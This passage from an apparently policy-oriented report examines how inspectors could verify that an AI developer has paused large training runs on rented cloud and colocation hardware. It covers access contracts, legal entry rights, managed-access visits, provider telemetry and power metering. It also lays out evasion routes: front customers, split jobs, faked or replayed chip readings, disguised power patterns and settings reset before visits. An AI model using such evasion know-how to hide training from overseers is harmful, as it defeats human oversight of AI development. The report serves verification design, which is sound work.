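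Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors review cloud providers' allocation logs and bills to find out how much computing each customer received, with reports twice a year. These reports could be useful here, but they would arrive far too late to confirm where a boundary was on a particular night.

### How well providers separate their customers

A log of settings is useful only if the settings work. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the most direct public evidence on whether they do. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for known weaknesses, many of them simple mistakes or outdated software. It rented or borrowed each cluster as an ordinary customer would.

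At some providers, the testers could see information about other tenants or read their data. The exposed tenants included banks, telephone companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. On one cluster, the testers could see 532 machines and other endpoints on the fast network, some of which belonged to other tenants. On another, they had rented four machines but could find 80 on the network. In the most serious case, they used two of their own accounts to show that one tenant could run programs on another's machines.

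The providers have since fixed the problems, and SemiAnalysis either checked the repairs or received written confirmation. Its article gives examples but no failure rate for the 25 companies, so readers can't use it to estimate how often cloud boundaries fail. Results also varied within a single company. In one test, Microsoft's Azure cloud met the minimum software versions for some components but not for another.

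Large AI developers probably have stronger boundaries than these results suggest. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading laboratories rent whole machines without the provider's software and generally limit the provider to read-only access to their systems. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also means the provider can tell inspectors less about what the machines are doing.

The main lesson for inspectors is to test the boundary from the inside. With the provider's permission, they could use the developer's machines to list every machine reachable on the fast network, then compare that list with the assignment log. If the log lists 2,500 machines for the developer but the test finds 2,580, the provider has to explain the other 80. This test would have caught the two network problems above. Inspectors should repeat it without warning, because a provider could correct the settings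 for a scheduled visit and change them back afterward.

Existing security audits are a useful start. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) cover tenant isolation and logging, and call for independent assessments at least once a year. Such an audit can show that a provider has sensible controls, but inspectors need to know which account a particular machine was assigned to at a given time.

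### Requiring single-tenant halls before a pause

Inspectors could avoid much of this work if the developer had to move its computing into halls with no other tenants before the pause began. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar step for countries, which would gather their AI chips in a few monitored data centers while companies kept ownership of the chips. This report extends their proposal to one developer in rented buildings.

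The developer would have to move its inference as well as its research, since the same chips can do both. If it left 50,000 chips in a cloud region to serve customers, inspectors would still need an assignment log to check that those chips had stayed within the boundary. An agreement could exempt a small number of chips for customers who need a server nearby, but their total across all regions would have to stay well below the 3,250 H100s needed for the 10^25 run.

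Inside a single-tenant hall, the wall, the power meters and the network would all cover the same machines. Inspectors could count every rack without seeing a neighbor's equipment, and a camera at the door would record any chips leaving. The rule would also make violations easier to prove, because any of the developer's chips found in a shared hall would be a violation, whatever they were used for. It would not stop the developer from using another company's account. The hall would also not be entirely private. Nanos and colleagues point out that even a customer with a whole data center has to separate its own staff from contractors, partner companies and academic collaborators.

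Moving the hardware would be expensive. If 20,000 chips were out of service for 30 days, the developer would lose 14.4 million chip-hours, worth about $43 million at $3 each. For 500,000 chips, the loss would be about $1.1 billion, not counting transport, new cabling or the buildings. Chips used for training might be idle anyway during a pause, but moving the others would interrupt service to the developer's customers.

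A cloud provider may be able to spend less by leaving the developer's chips in place and moving other customers' work out of the hall. Most customers don't know which machine they are using, so the provider could use software to reassign them to machines elsewhere. The provider would need enough spare chips of a suitable type in another hall, and customers with large reserved clusters might refuse to move mid-project.

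Contracts would slow both options. Morgan Lewis notes that colocation agreements can last up to a decade, and that leaving can involve termination fees, deadlines for removing equipment and rules for destroying data. Anthropic has committed to minimum payments to Amazon, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent Amazon from supplying the same computing in a dedicated hall if both companies agreed.

Finding enough empty halls would be harder, because few are vacant and Anthropic, for example, usually has to book capacity at least a year ahead. If a pause had to begin within a few weeks, a strict rule would mean turning off most of the chips still in shared halls. A more practical rule would apply to every new contract immediately and give the developer a fixed deadline to move its largest existing clusters. Until then, the clusters in shared halls could stay on only if the provider kept a protected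 assignment log and let inspectors test the boundary without warning.

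## Entering a provider's building without exposing other customers

Once inspectors know which machines are the developer's, they need permission to reach them. The provider controls entry to the building, and inspectors may have to walk past the cages of other customers, such as a bank or a rival AI company. The developer can agree to an inspection of its own hardware, records and staff, but it can't agree on behalf of the provider or the other tenants.

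The hosting arrangement determines how much access the developer can grant inspectors. A developer with a locked cage owns the servers inside and can open them for an inspector if the landlord lets the inspector into the building. In a cloud region, the provider owns the servers too, so the developer can do little more than waive the confidentiality of its own account. If the developer rents from a neocloud that leases a hall, inspectors need both the neocloud and its landlord to agree.

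### What contracts allow

Colocation contracts usually let a tenant bring visitors to its own space if they show identification and follow the house rules. An inspector could therefore enter a cage as the developer's guest without any new legal right. But a guest can't insist on seeing the building's power equipment, the meet-me room or the landlord's records, and inspectors need all three to check the boundary.

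Cloud contracts, such as AWS's, normally offer only an auditor's report. The audit may be largely paperwork, since most steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for the auditor to examine policies and records.

A developer could get better terms by putting an inspection clause into every new contract before a pause began. No published AI proposal appears to contain sample wording for such a clause. The table lists what the clause may need to cover.

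| Term | What the contract would say | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| People | Any inspector from a named organization may enter after a background check | The provider objects to inspectors one by one |
| Places | Inspectors may see the developer's space, the power and network rooms that serve it, and the outside of neighboring spaces | Inspectors can see the cage but not where its cables go |
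| Notice | 24 hours for a routine visit, and two hours for a fixed number of visits a year | The developer has days to prepare |
| Records | The provider sends floor plans, door records and chip assignments straight to inspectors | The developer edits them first |
| Landlords | The provider must obtain the same rights from any company it leases from | A neocloud agrees but its landlord refuses |
| Other tenants | Every tenant's contract says that escorted inspectors may pass its equipment | A neighbor objects on the day |
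| Damage | An insurance policy covers outages that inspectors cause | The provider refuses for fear of claims |

Insurance is important because, according to Morgan Lewis, colocation landlords typically cap their liability and exclude consequential losses. If an inspector accidentally cut the power to a neighbor's cage, the landlord might owe that neighbor only a small credit, and the neighbor would bear most of the cost. Few tenants would accept that risk for the sake of an agreement someone else made.

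The developer's bargaining power would vary by provider. A landlord building a campus for one large tenant, as TeraWulf is doing for Anthropic in Kentucky, has a strong reason to accept an unusual clause, while a colocation company with no vacant space and dozens of other customers has little. Existing contracts are harder to change, but the developer could try to renegotiate them when it renews or requests more space.

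Even with an access clause, a provider could turn inspectors away. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but a court might take months to order entry, if it did so at all. The pause agreement should therefore make the developer responsible for any refusal, for instance by requiring it to stop using the site within a few days.

A government could also pressure providers through the supply of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. His proposal is aimed at AI developers, but a government could set the same condition for the companies that host them.

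A similar arrangement already exists on a small scale. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm is the outside security consultant, with US Commerce Department approval, for the GPU section of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at a Saudi university. The firm wants such roles to become a regular part of AI deployments and acknowledges its own stake in that proposal.

### European banks' rights to inspect cloud providers

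European banks already have a legal right to inspect their cloud providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA is meant to stop a technology failure from spreading through the financial system. When a bank relies on a provider for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. The largest cloud companies now offer financial customers a standard addendum covering these rights.

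DORA also lets a bank and its provider agree on a different form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Inspectors of a shared data center would need a similar provision, but a provider could use it to replace every visit with a certificate. DORA's detailed rules don't let banks rely on certificates alone indefinitely for their most important functions. An inspection clause for AI developers should go further and list the acceptable substitutes for each thing that inspectors can't see.

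Banks can also share an audit. Since the late 2010s, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, has jointly audited large cloud providers, so each provider deals with one team instead of dozens. The same approach could work if Anthropic and OpenAI both paused and had chips in the same cloud region. One team would visit once and write a separate report on each company, which the other company would not see.

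Public supervisors have stronger powers than the banks. Three EU financial regulators can jointly name technology companies as critical and supervise them directly (Insurance Journal, 2025). Their inspectors may enter any of these companies' business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They normally give reasonable notice but can skip it if a warning would defeat the inspection's purpose.

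A company that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $365 billion, that would be up to $10 million a day. The regulators can inspect buildings outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country doesn't object, so they could not rely on this law alone to enter a data center in Indiana.

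The regulators named the first 19 critical companies in November 2025. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European arms of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses. It also includes two large colocation companies, Equinix and InterXion. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* counts a third company on the list, Colt, as a data center operator.

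The regulators have not selected CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale, Fluidstack or SpaceX. They select companies because banks depend on them, so a cloud provider that rents mainly to AI laboratories would probably not qualify, however many chips it had.

Each designated company must pay annual oversight fees and appoint a legal entity to deal with its supervisor, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* An AI inspection regime could borrow both ideas. But there seems to be no public account yet of an on-site inspection under these powers, so while DORA shows that large providers can accept a right of entry, it doesn't show how well a visit to a shared hall works. The regulators also couldn't use DORA to check a training pause, because the law concerns financial stability.

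### Entry by order of the US government

Most of the sites in Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts are in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable government searches. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that the city could not punish the owner of a locked warehouse for refusing entry to a fire inspector who had no warrant. A data center operator could rely on the same principle.

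A warrant for a routine inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Supreme Court explained that inspectors can get a warrant by showing a judge that they chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, even without evidence that the business has broken the law. Random selection from the developer's list of sites would fit that description well, but Congress would first have to pass a law authorizing the inspections.

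Congress can allow inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though cities have regulated them for centuries. Data centers would be even harder to add. Inspectors should assume that they need either consent or a warrant, and that a warrant for the developer's hall doesn't cover a neighboring customer's cage.

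When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, many of the plants' owners had never agreed to any inspection. The law Congress passed to carry out the treaty requires officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses. A law on AI inspections could also require a warrant when a data center's owner refuses.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people acting for it. An auditor that a developer hires voluntarily needs only the permission of the companies involved, and contracts granting that permission could be in place much sooner than a new law. But if the government directed the auditor's work, a court might treat the auditor as a government agent.

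### What the White House accord requires

The closest thing to a national commitment on AI auditing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. Each company is to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether its internal controls work, and a committee of its board is to review the findings, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The steps are voluntary, although the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law.

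In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also plan to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does not appear to give auditors any right to enter a hosting company's building. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed the accord, but neither signed it. Google and SpaceX, which both rent chips to Anthropic, did sign. They committed to audits of their own controls, which is different from letting Anthropic's auditor into their data centers.

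The accord is also vague about the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her examples are relevant to a pause. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope, or might review controls it had helped design. A developer could similarly hire an auditor to examine its offices and logs but not its rented data centers, and still publish a favorable report.

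An agreement to pause should therefore specify how rigorous the audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels." The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception. A promise to stop training needs a level near the top, because the developer could gain a great deal by cheating. According to the paper, the higher levels still need technical work before auditors can use them. In a rented building, auditors would also need the provider's cooperation, because a developer can't offer continuous access to a control plane it doesn't run.

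### What happened to bystanders in two FBI raids

A 2009 FBI raid shows what can happen to other tenants when officials enter a shared data center without a plan to protect them. On April 2, agents investigating alleged fraud against telephone companies raided Core IP Networks, a hosting company in Dallas, and took its equipment. The company's chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. One of them, Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, asked a federal court to order the return of its servers. The judge refused, finding that the FBI had probable cause to take them.

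In June 2011, FBI agents went to a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss company DigitalOne rented space for its customers' servers. DigitalOne's chief executive told *The New York Times* that the FBI was interested in one customer but took three enclosures of equipment that dozens of customers used. He suggested that the agents might have mistaken each enclosure for a single server. Several unrelated websites went offline, including the bookmarking service Pinboard.

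In both cases the agents were collecting evidence of a crime, while inspectors checking a pause would mostly need to look and measure. The rules could forbid inspectors to unplug, switch off or remove any machine. If they needed to see inside one of the developer's servers, the developer's technician could take it out of service and open it. The floor plan should also identify every server in a shared enclosure, to avoid repeating the mistake DigitalOne described.

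### How chemical and nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Inspectors of chemical and nuclear plants have worked on this problem for decades. Their solution is managed access, which lets a host protect unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The table compares three versions.

| | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Visit under the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Unannounced visit to a centrifuge enrichment plant |
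|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Usually 24 hours; as little as two on a site where inspectors are already working | None; inspectors enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of asking |
| Protection for the host | Covers over equipment, limits on sampling, access to a random selection of buildings | Arrangements that protect commercial and security secrets | A route and activities agreed in advance |
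| Duty to inspectors | The host must try to show that anything it covered is unrelated to the alleged violation | The arrangements must still allow credible assurance that nothing is undeclared | Inspectors must be able to look for signs of highly enriched uranium production |
| Record of use | No country is known to have requested one | Regular | Regular |

The chemical treaty has the most detailed rules. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether a relevant substance is present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose. Countries have practiced these inspections but never carried one out for real, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a host with something to hide.

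The enrichment plant visits are a better model for a data center because inspectors have used them regularly since the 1980s. The six countries with centrifuge technology agreed on the method in 1983 with the IAEA and the European nuclear agency Euratom. The owners didn't want anyone to study their centrifuges. The inspectors mainly needed to know whether anyone had rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, which they could check without learning how a centrifuge works. Inspectors usually make four to twelve visits a year, at times the operator can't predict.

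The secrets at an enrichment plant belong mainly to the operator, who took part in the arrangements, while those in a shared data center also belong to tenants who may not know about the developer's promise. Inspectors walking through a plant can see a new pipe, but from the aisle of a data center they can't tell a training job from any other work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off its computers to protect information unrelated to the inspection, but inspectors of a data center need to know what some of the computers are doing.

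The biggest difference between inspecting chemical sites and inspecting computing clusters is speed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspection team arrives in the country before letting it into the disputed area. In that time, 220,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^25 operations each.

### The visit, step by step

No proposal for AI inspections appears to describe a visit to one tenant in a shared hall, so this procedure adapts the chemical and nuclear inspection rules. Suppose a cloud provider has a hall with 1,000 racks. The developer has declared 625 of them, which hold 20,000 H100s, and other tenants use the remaining 375.

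The provider, the developer and the inspectors would agree on most of the details months before the visit. They would prepare a numbered floor plan, several possible routes, a list of instruments and a list of questions the provider must answer. The provider would also ask its other customers what they need covered. A bank may care only about labels and screens, while a rival AI company may not want anyone to count its network cables.

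The inspectors give one contact at the provider and one at the developer two hours' notice before entering. The developer couldn't remove 100 racks unnoticed in that time, but it could save a checkpoint, stop a training run and switch the chips to inference within a few minutes. The notice should therefore oblige the provider to preserve the previous month's door records, camera footage and chip assignments. Inspectors would check the hardware during the visit and use these records to find out what happened before they arrived.

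The other tenants would get no warning of an inspection, because a tenant acting as a front for the developer could use it to prepare. Their contracts therefore have to include consent in advance, and the provider needs to have covers ready for their equipment.

At the entrance, the inspectors show identification and leave their phones, watches and cameras in a locker. A guard checks that their instruments match the agreed list. The team should be small, perhaps four people in two pairs. Each pair has an escort from the provider, who protects the other customers, and one from the developer, who can answer questions and open the developer's racks. The escorts can stop an inspector from crossing a marked line, but they can't choose which of the developer's racks the pair examines.

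The inspectors choose one of the agreed routes by rolling a die, so the developer can't prepare just one aisle for the visit. Where possible, each route should stay close to the outside wall or the developer's own rows, because a detour through a service corridor is easier than covering 50 of other customers' racks. Over several visits, the routes must also let inspectors see every side of the boundary, because the developer could hide an extra cable at a wall they never saw.

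To hide other customers' equipment, the provider could put freestanding screens in the aisle, with a gap for air, and place small covers over labels and displays. A cloth over the rack could make air-cooled servers overheat, because they draw in cold air at the front and blow out hot air at the back. The provider's staff, never the developer's, would put up the screens and covers and attach numbered seals.

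Anyone determined could cut such a seal, but inspectors would see the cut. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspection technology in general should meet this standard. Making tampering evident, as the IAEA does, is more realistic than making it impossible.

Inspectors would then count chips and trace cables on the developer's side of the line. The provider may worry that an instrument they use contains a hidden radio, and the inspectors may worry that the provider has altered it. One remedy from arms control is to bring several identical instruments. The inspectors pick one at random for the visit and another to take apart later, while the provider examines a third. The instrument used in the visit then stays in a sealed box at the site, so it can't carry another customer's data out.

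Some instruments could be built to show only a yes-or-no result. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. A label scanner could work the same way. The developer's declared serial numbers would be loaded into the scanner before the visit, and it would show green if a label matched one of them and red if it didn't. If an escort accidentally led the inspectors to another customer's server, they would learn that it wasn't on the developer's list, but not its serial number.

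The provider could answer yes-or-no questions about the neighbors in the same way. For example, inspectors need to know whether any fast network cable connects the developer's racks to another tenant's, and the answer reveals little else. But a series of answers can reveal much more. If inspectors knew that a neighbor used less than 10 megawatts, they could ask whether it used more than five, then keep halving the range. Ten answers would give its power use to within about 10 kilowatts, less than a single rack of H100s needs. The parties should agree on the questions before the visit and allow follow-ups only when there is evidence that something is wrong.

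Disagreements are likely, so the agreement needs a referee who can join by telephone and rule within an hour or two. While the referee decides, a seal and a camera protect the disputed area, and nobody alters or reassigns the equipment. If the provider still refuses access, inspectors record the racks as unconfirmed and count their full capacity as unexplained. Twelve racks holding a total of 384 chips could supply about 830,000 chip-hours in 90 days, or 12% of what a 10^25 FLOP training run needs. One such dispute would be tolerable, but nine would be too many because they would leave enough unexplained capacity for the whole run.

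Before the inspectors leave, the provider checks their notes for information about other tenants. The provider may black out another tenant's name, but not a finding about the developer. If the provider and the inspectors disagree about a passage, the notes stay in a sealed envelope at the site until the referee has read them. Other tenants whose equipment the inspectors passed should each receive a short account of where the inspectors went and what they could see.

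### Whether the covers could hide the training

A developer could hide its training on the covered racks. The chemical treaty partly addresses this problem by requiring a host that covers something to make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item is unrelated to the alleged violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. Under the same rule in a shared hall, a provider could cover another customer's rack but would have to offer some other proof that the developer wasn't using it.

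Inspectors wouldn't need this proof for every rack. Suppose the developer has hidden 3,250 H100s, enough for a 10^25 run in 90 days, in 102 of the 375 covered racks. Ten covered racks chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 102. If the developer instead spread the chips across ten similar halls, using ten racks in each, checking ten random covered racks per hall would have about a 94% chance of including at least one rack that holds them.

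The provider would then have to prove who controls each chosen rack. Servers commonly have a locator light that an administrator can turn on remotely to help a technician find the machine. A neutral auditor could call the tenant named on the provider's floor plan and ask it to turn on the light at a time the inspectors choose. The inspectors would see the light come on without learning the tenant's name. This would work for tenants that manage their own servers, but in many cloud regions only the provider can control the light. There, the tenant would have to show the auditor that it was running a program on the chosen machine.

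Other customers in the building may not want even an auditor to know what they rent. The provider could let each customer choose from several approved auditors, including the firm that already audits that customer's own systems. A national intelligence agency would probably refuse all of them, so its racks would have to go into a separate hall, or inspectors would have to treat them as unconfirmed.

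A front customer would pass all these checks. The floor plan would name it correctly, it would answer the auditor's call, and the light would come on. Removing the covers wouldn't help much either, because inspectors would see the same servers and cables that any lawful customer might have. To expose a front customer, inspectors would need evidence about who pays for the work and who receives the results.

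A dishonest provider would be harder to deal with, since its staff draw the floor plan, put up the covers and escort the inspectors. Amazon and Google are both providers to Anthropic and investors in it, so inspectors can't assume that a provider has no interest in the result. They could reduce the risk by keeping their own copy of each floor plan, hiring the auditor themselves and finding each tenant's telephone number independently. They should also interview the provider's technicians without a manager in the room, since a technician who repairs the racks behind the covers may know if the floor plan names the wrong tenant.

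## What provider records and independent sensors can show about each tenant's use

Inspectors who reach the developer's racks can count them but can't see what they are computing. To find out, inspectors could use the provider's records, which already exist but come from a company with its own interests. They could also install their own instruments, but these would cost more, and researchers have barely tested them outside the laboratory.

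### What a provider knows without reading customers' data

Providers collect data about their customers' computing to bill for it and keep it running. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The table shows what they found.

| Record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
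|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, login times | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Almost never |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, usually by making the work slower |
| Machine readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, usually by making the work slower |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

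The bill alone sets a ceiling on how much training an account could have done. If it shows 5,000 H100s for 90 days, those chips could have performed at most 3.8 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. Inspectors could therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on that account, but not one of 10^25, because the same chips could perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization.

A provider has to tell training from inference by patterns in chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Inference needs steady internet traffic, because customers send questions and receive answers.

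Nvidia GPUs can also report their power draw, temperature, memory use and a few other figures once a second without slowing down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these figures from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used them to train a classifier to recognize training. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it also flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 jobs a day that involved no training would have about 30 false alarms to investigate. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of methods for disguising training. Detection fell to 43% for the hardest family when the classifier had not been trained on examples of it.

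Even a provider with all these readings usually can't tell which model a customer is training, what data it uses or who will receive the result. Heim and colleagues judged that verifying such details would require the provider to look at the customer's code or data, which its service is designed to prevent.

### When the tenant brings its own hardware

A colocation landlord doesn't bill for chip-hours or get readings from the chips, because the tenant owns the servers. It can measure the tenant's power use, but this is a poor substitute because newer chips do more computing per watt. A landlord that measures 28 megawatts can't convert that figure into a number of operations without knowing which chips are in the cage.

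Some large cloud rentals give a laboratory whole machines without the provider's software, so the provider may not know how busy the chips are.

Ownership also affects whether inspectors can trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud tenant controls only its own programs, while a company that operates the hardware controls all the software on it and could switch off the readings or fake them. Their method would then need chips with built-in tamper protection. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running a hidden job, and that no improvement to the classifier would help. In a colocation cage, where the developer operates the hardware, inspectors should therefore treat chip readings as part of the developer's declaration.

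### The 2024 proposal to make providers intermediaries

Heim and colleagues wanted governments to use providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers said about their work, and cut off any that broke the rules.

Verification would begin with a list of the provider's clusters that are large enough for frontier training. The provider would take readings from known jobs on them to learn what training looks like. It would then confirm the identity of each customer that wanted such a cluster, ask what the cluster was for, and compare the answer with readings from the customer's jobs. If they didn't match, the provider would question the customer and perhaps report the mismatch to the regulator. Providers can already close a customer's account, so enforcement at that level would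 be easy, but they couldn't block a particular model without seeing the customer's work.

The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order, which called for American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this record-keeping to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no government appears to have adopted the full scheme since.

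A developer that paused voluntarily could use contracts to adapt part of the 2024 proposal, which was designed for governments. It could instruct every provider to send the developer's billing records and cluster readings to the inspectors. This would require no law and no data about other tenants.

### Detecting a job split between accounts or providers

If a rule applies only above a certain size, a developer can divide a large job into small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to a money launderer who makes many small deposits to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Their solution relies on five assumptions:

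- Fewer than ten providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job without reading its data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using customer numbers in place of names.
- A developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months, because a slower one would be out of date.

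Each provider first compares a job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, so that the pieces of a divided job can still exceed it.

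The second step combines one customer's suspicious jobs from all providers. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued from the last one's checkpoint, and of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a developer ran twelve jobs of 10^25 operations in sequence across four providers, each job would be under the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would trigger an inspection.

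Seferis and Fist argue that the method would work but did not test it on real jobs. They argue mainly that a disguise can only add activity to a training job and can't reduce the computing it needs, so a job above the thresholds stays above them. They acknowledge that a developer could defeat the method by training parts of a model with almost no communication between them. The experiments they cited had cut traffic about 500-fold, on models of up to a billion parameters. Researchers have since trained much larger models across distant sites, but those sites still had to exchange updates. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so sites that synchronized it three times an hour without compression would each send more than 14 terabytes a day. Developers also copy whole models for ordinary reasons, such as releasing a new one, so inspectors would have to look for exchanges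 that repeat on a schedule.

The method is less useful for a developer that has paused training but still serves customers. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a prohibited run staying below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold would be the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s. A large inference service would exceed it immediately, so nearly all of the developer's computing would be referred for inspection, and inspectors would still have to work out what it was doing. With a limit of 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 110 H100s, or 14 ordinary servers, and many other customers would exceed it too. The assumption about the number of providers would also be weaker, because more than ten companies can probably supply the 3,250 H100s needed to complete a 10^25 run in 90 days.

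Because the second step examines one known customer at a time, it would also miss work that the developer ran through a front customer.

### Whether inspectors can rely on providers

Heim and colleagues recognized that many AI companies were hyperscalers or had close partnerships with them. They wanted reporting rules to cover these cases so that a company couldn't avoid them by calling its computing internal. Their solution still depends on the provider's honesty, and the provider may have reasons to protect or harm the developer.

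A provider that has invested in the developer, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI, could reduce the value of its stake by reporting a violation. It might also put its future income at risk, since a developer that lost its customers' trust might be unable to make its minimum payments. But those payments don't depend on what the chips are doing, so a provider would earn little extra by helping with a secret run. SpaceX has more to lose, because Anthropic can leave at short notice.

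However, providers that compete with the developer, such as Google and SpaceX, might benefit if it appeared to have broken its promise. The developer would also have good reason not to give these providers more detailed readings, which could reveal how it runs its models.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by relying most on records that someone else can check. To hide a 10^25 run, a provider would have to leave about $21 million off its invoices or bill it to another name. The provider's financial auditors might notice the missing revenue, and inspectors could compare the invoices with the developer's bank statements. Inspectors have no similar outside record for checking how busy the chips were, and an employee could change those readings without affecting anyone's accounts.

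Inspectors should also set the detector's sensitivity themselves. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and an alarm is triggered when that probability passes a chosen threshold. They expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold that misses very little, and a provider to prefer a higher one that flags fewer legitimate customers. If the provider sends only its alarms, inspectors are limited to the threshold it chose, so they should ask for the underlying readings.

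### Power meters on a building or hall

An electricity meter that inspectors own and seal doesn't depend on anyone's records. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second.

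The simulation assumes that one job uses 90% of the AI power and eight smaller training jobs share the rest. A shared building may have no such dominant job. The meter could raise an alarm at a neighbor's lawful training. It might also miss a small secret run behind a large lawful one, though the researchers did not test this. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, uses power in a rhythm similar to that of training.

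To measure the developer's power use alone, inspectors have to put the meter on cables that supply only the developer, such as those of a leased hall or a cage with its own circuits. In a cloud region, they would need a meter on each of the developer's racks, and even then the readings would include other tenants' use if they shared a rack with the developer.

A developer can hide the rhythm, but doing so can take much more computing. The most effective disguise in the simulations escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small training experiment, it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a developer completing the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days would need about 6,300 H100s instead of 3,250.

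Inspectors could also use the total energy to estimate how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would fit within a plausible electricity bill. In simplified form, their limit is:

hidden operations = unexplained energy / lowest energy per hidden operation

The unexplained energy is the difference between the most and the least energy that the declared work and overheads could plausibly have used. This difference is large because the energy for one operation depends on the numbers being processed, their format and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter can measure.

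On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of the hardware's capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers found a way to hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which include letting inspectors re-run the declared work and observe the chips' settings.

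As a rough guide, 41% of a hall with 20,000 H100s is 8,200 chips, more than enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. A limit of 5.9% would leave room for only 1,180, which is too few. But at a site with 220,000 chips, 5.9% is about 13,000, which is again more than enough. Energy readings could therefore help rule out such a run in a single hall if the developer cooperated fully, but not at the largest sites.

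### Sensors on individual chips

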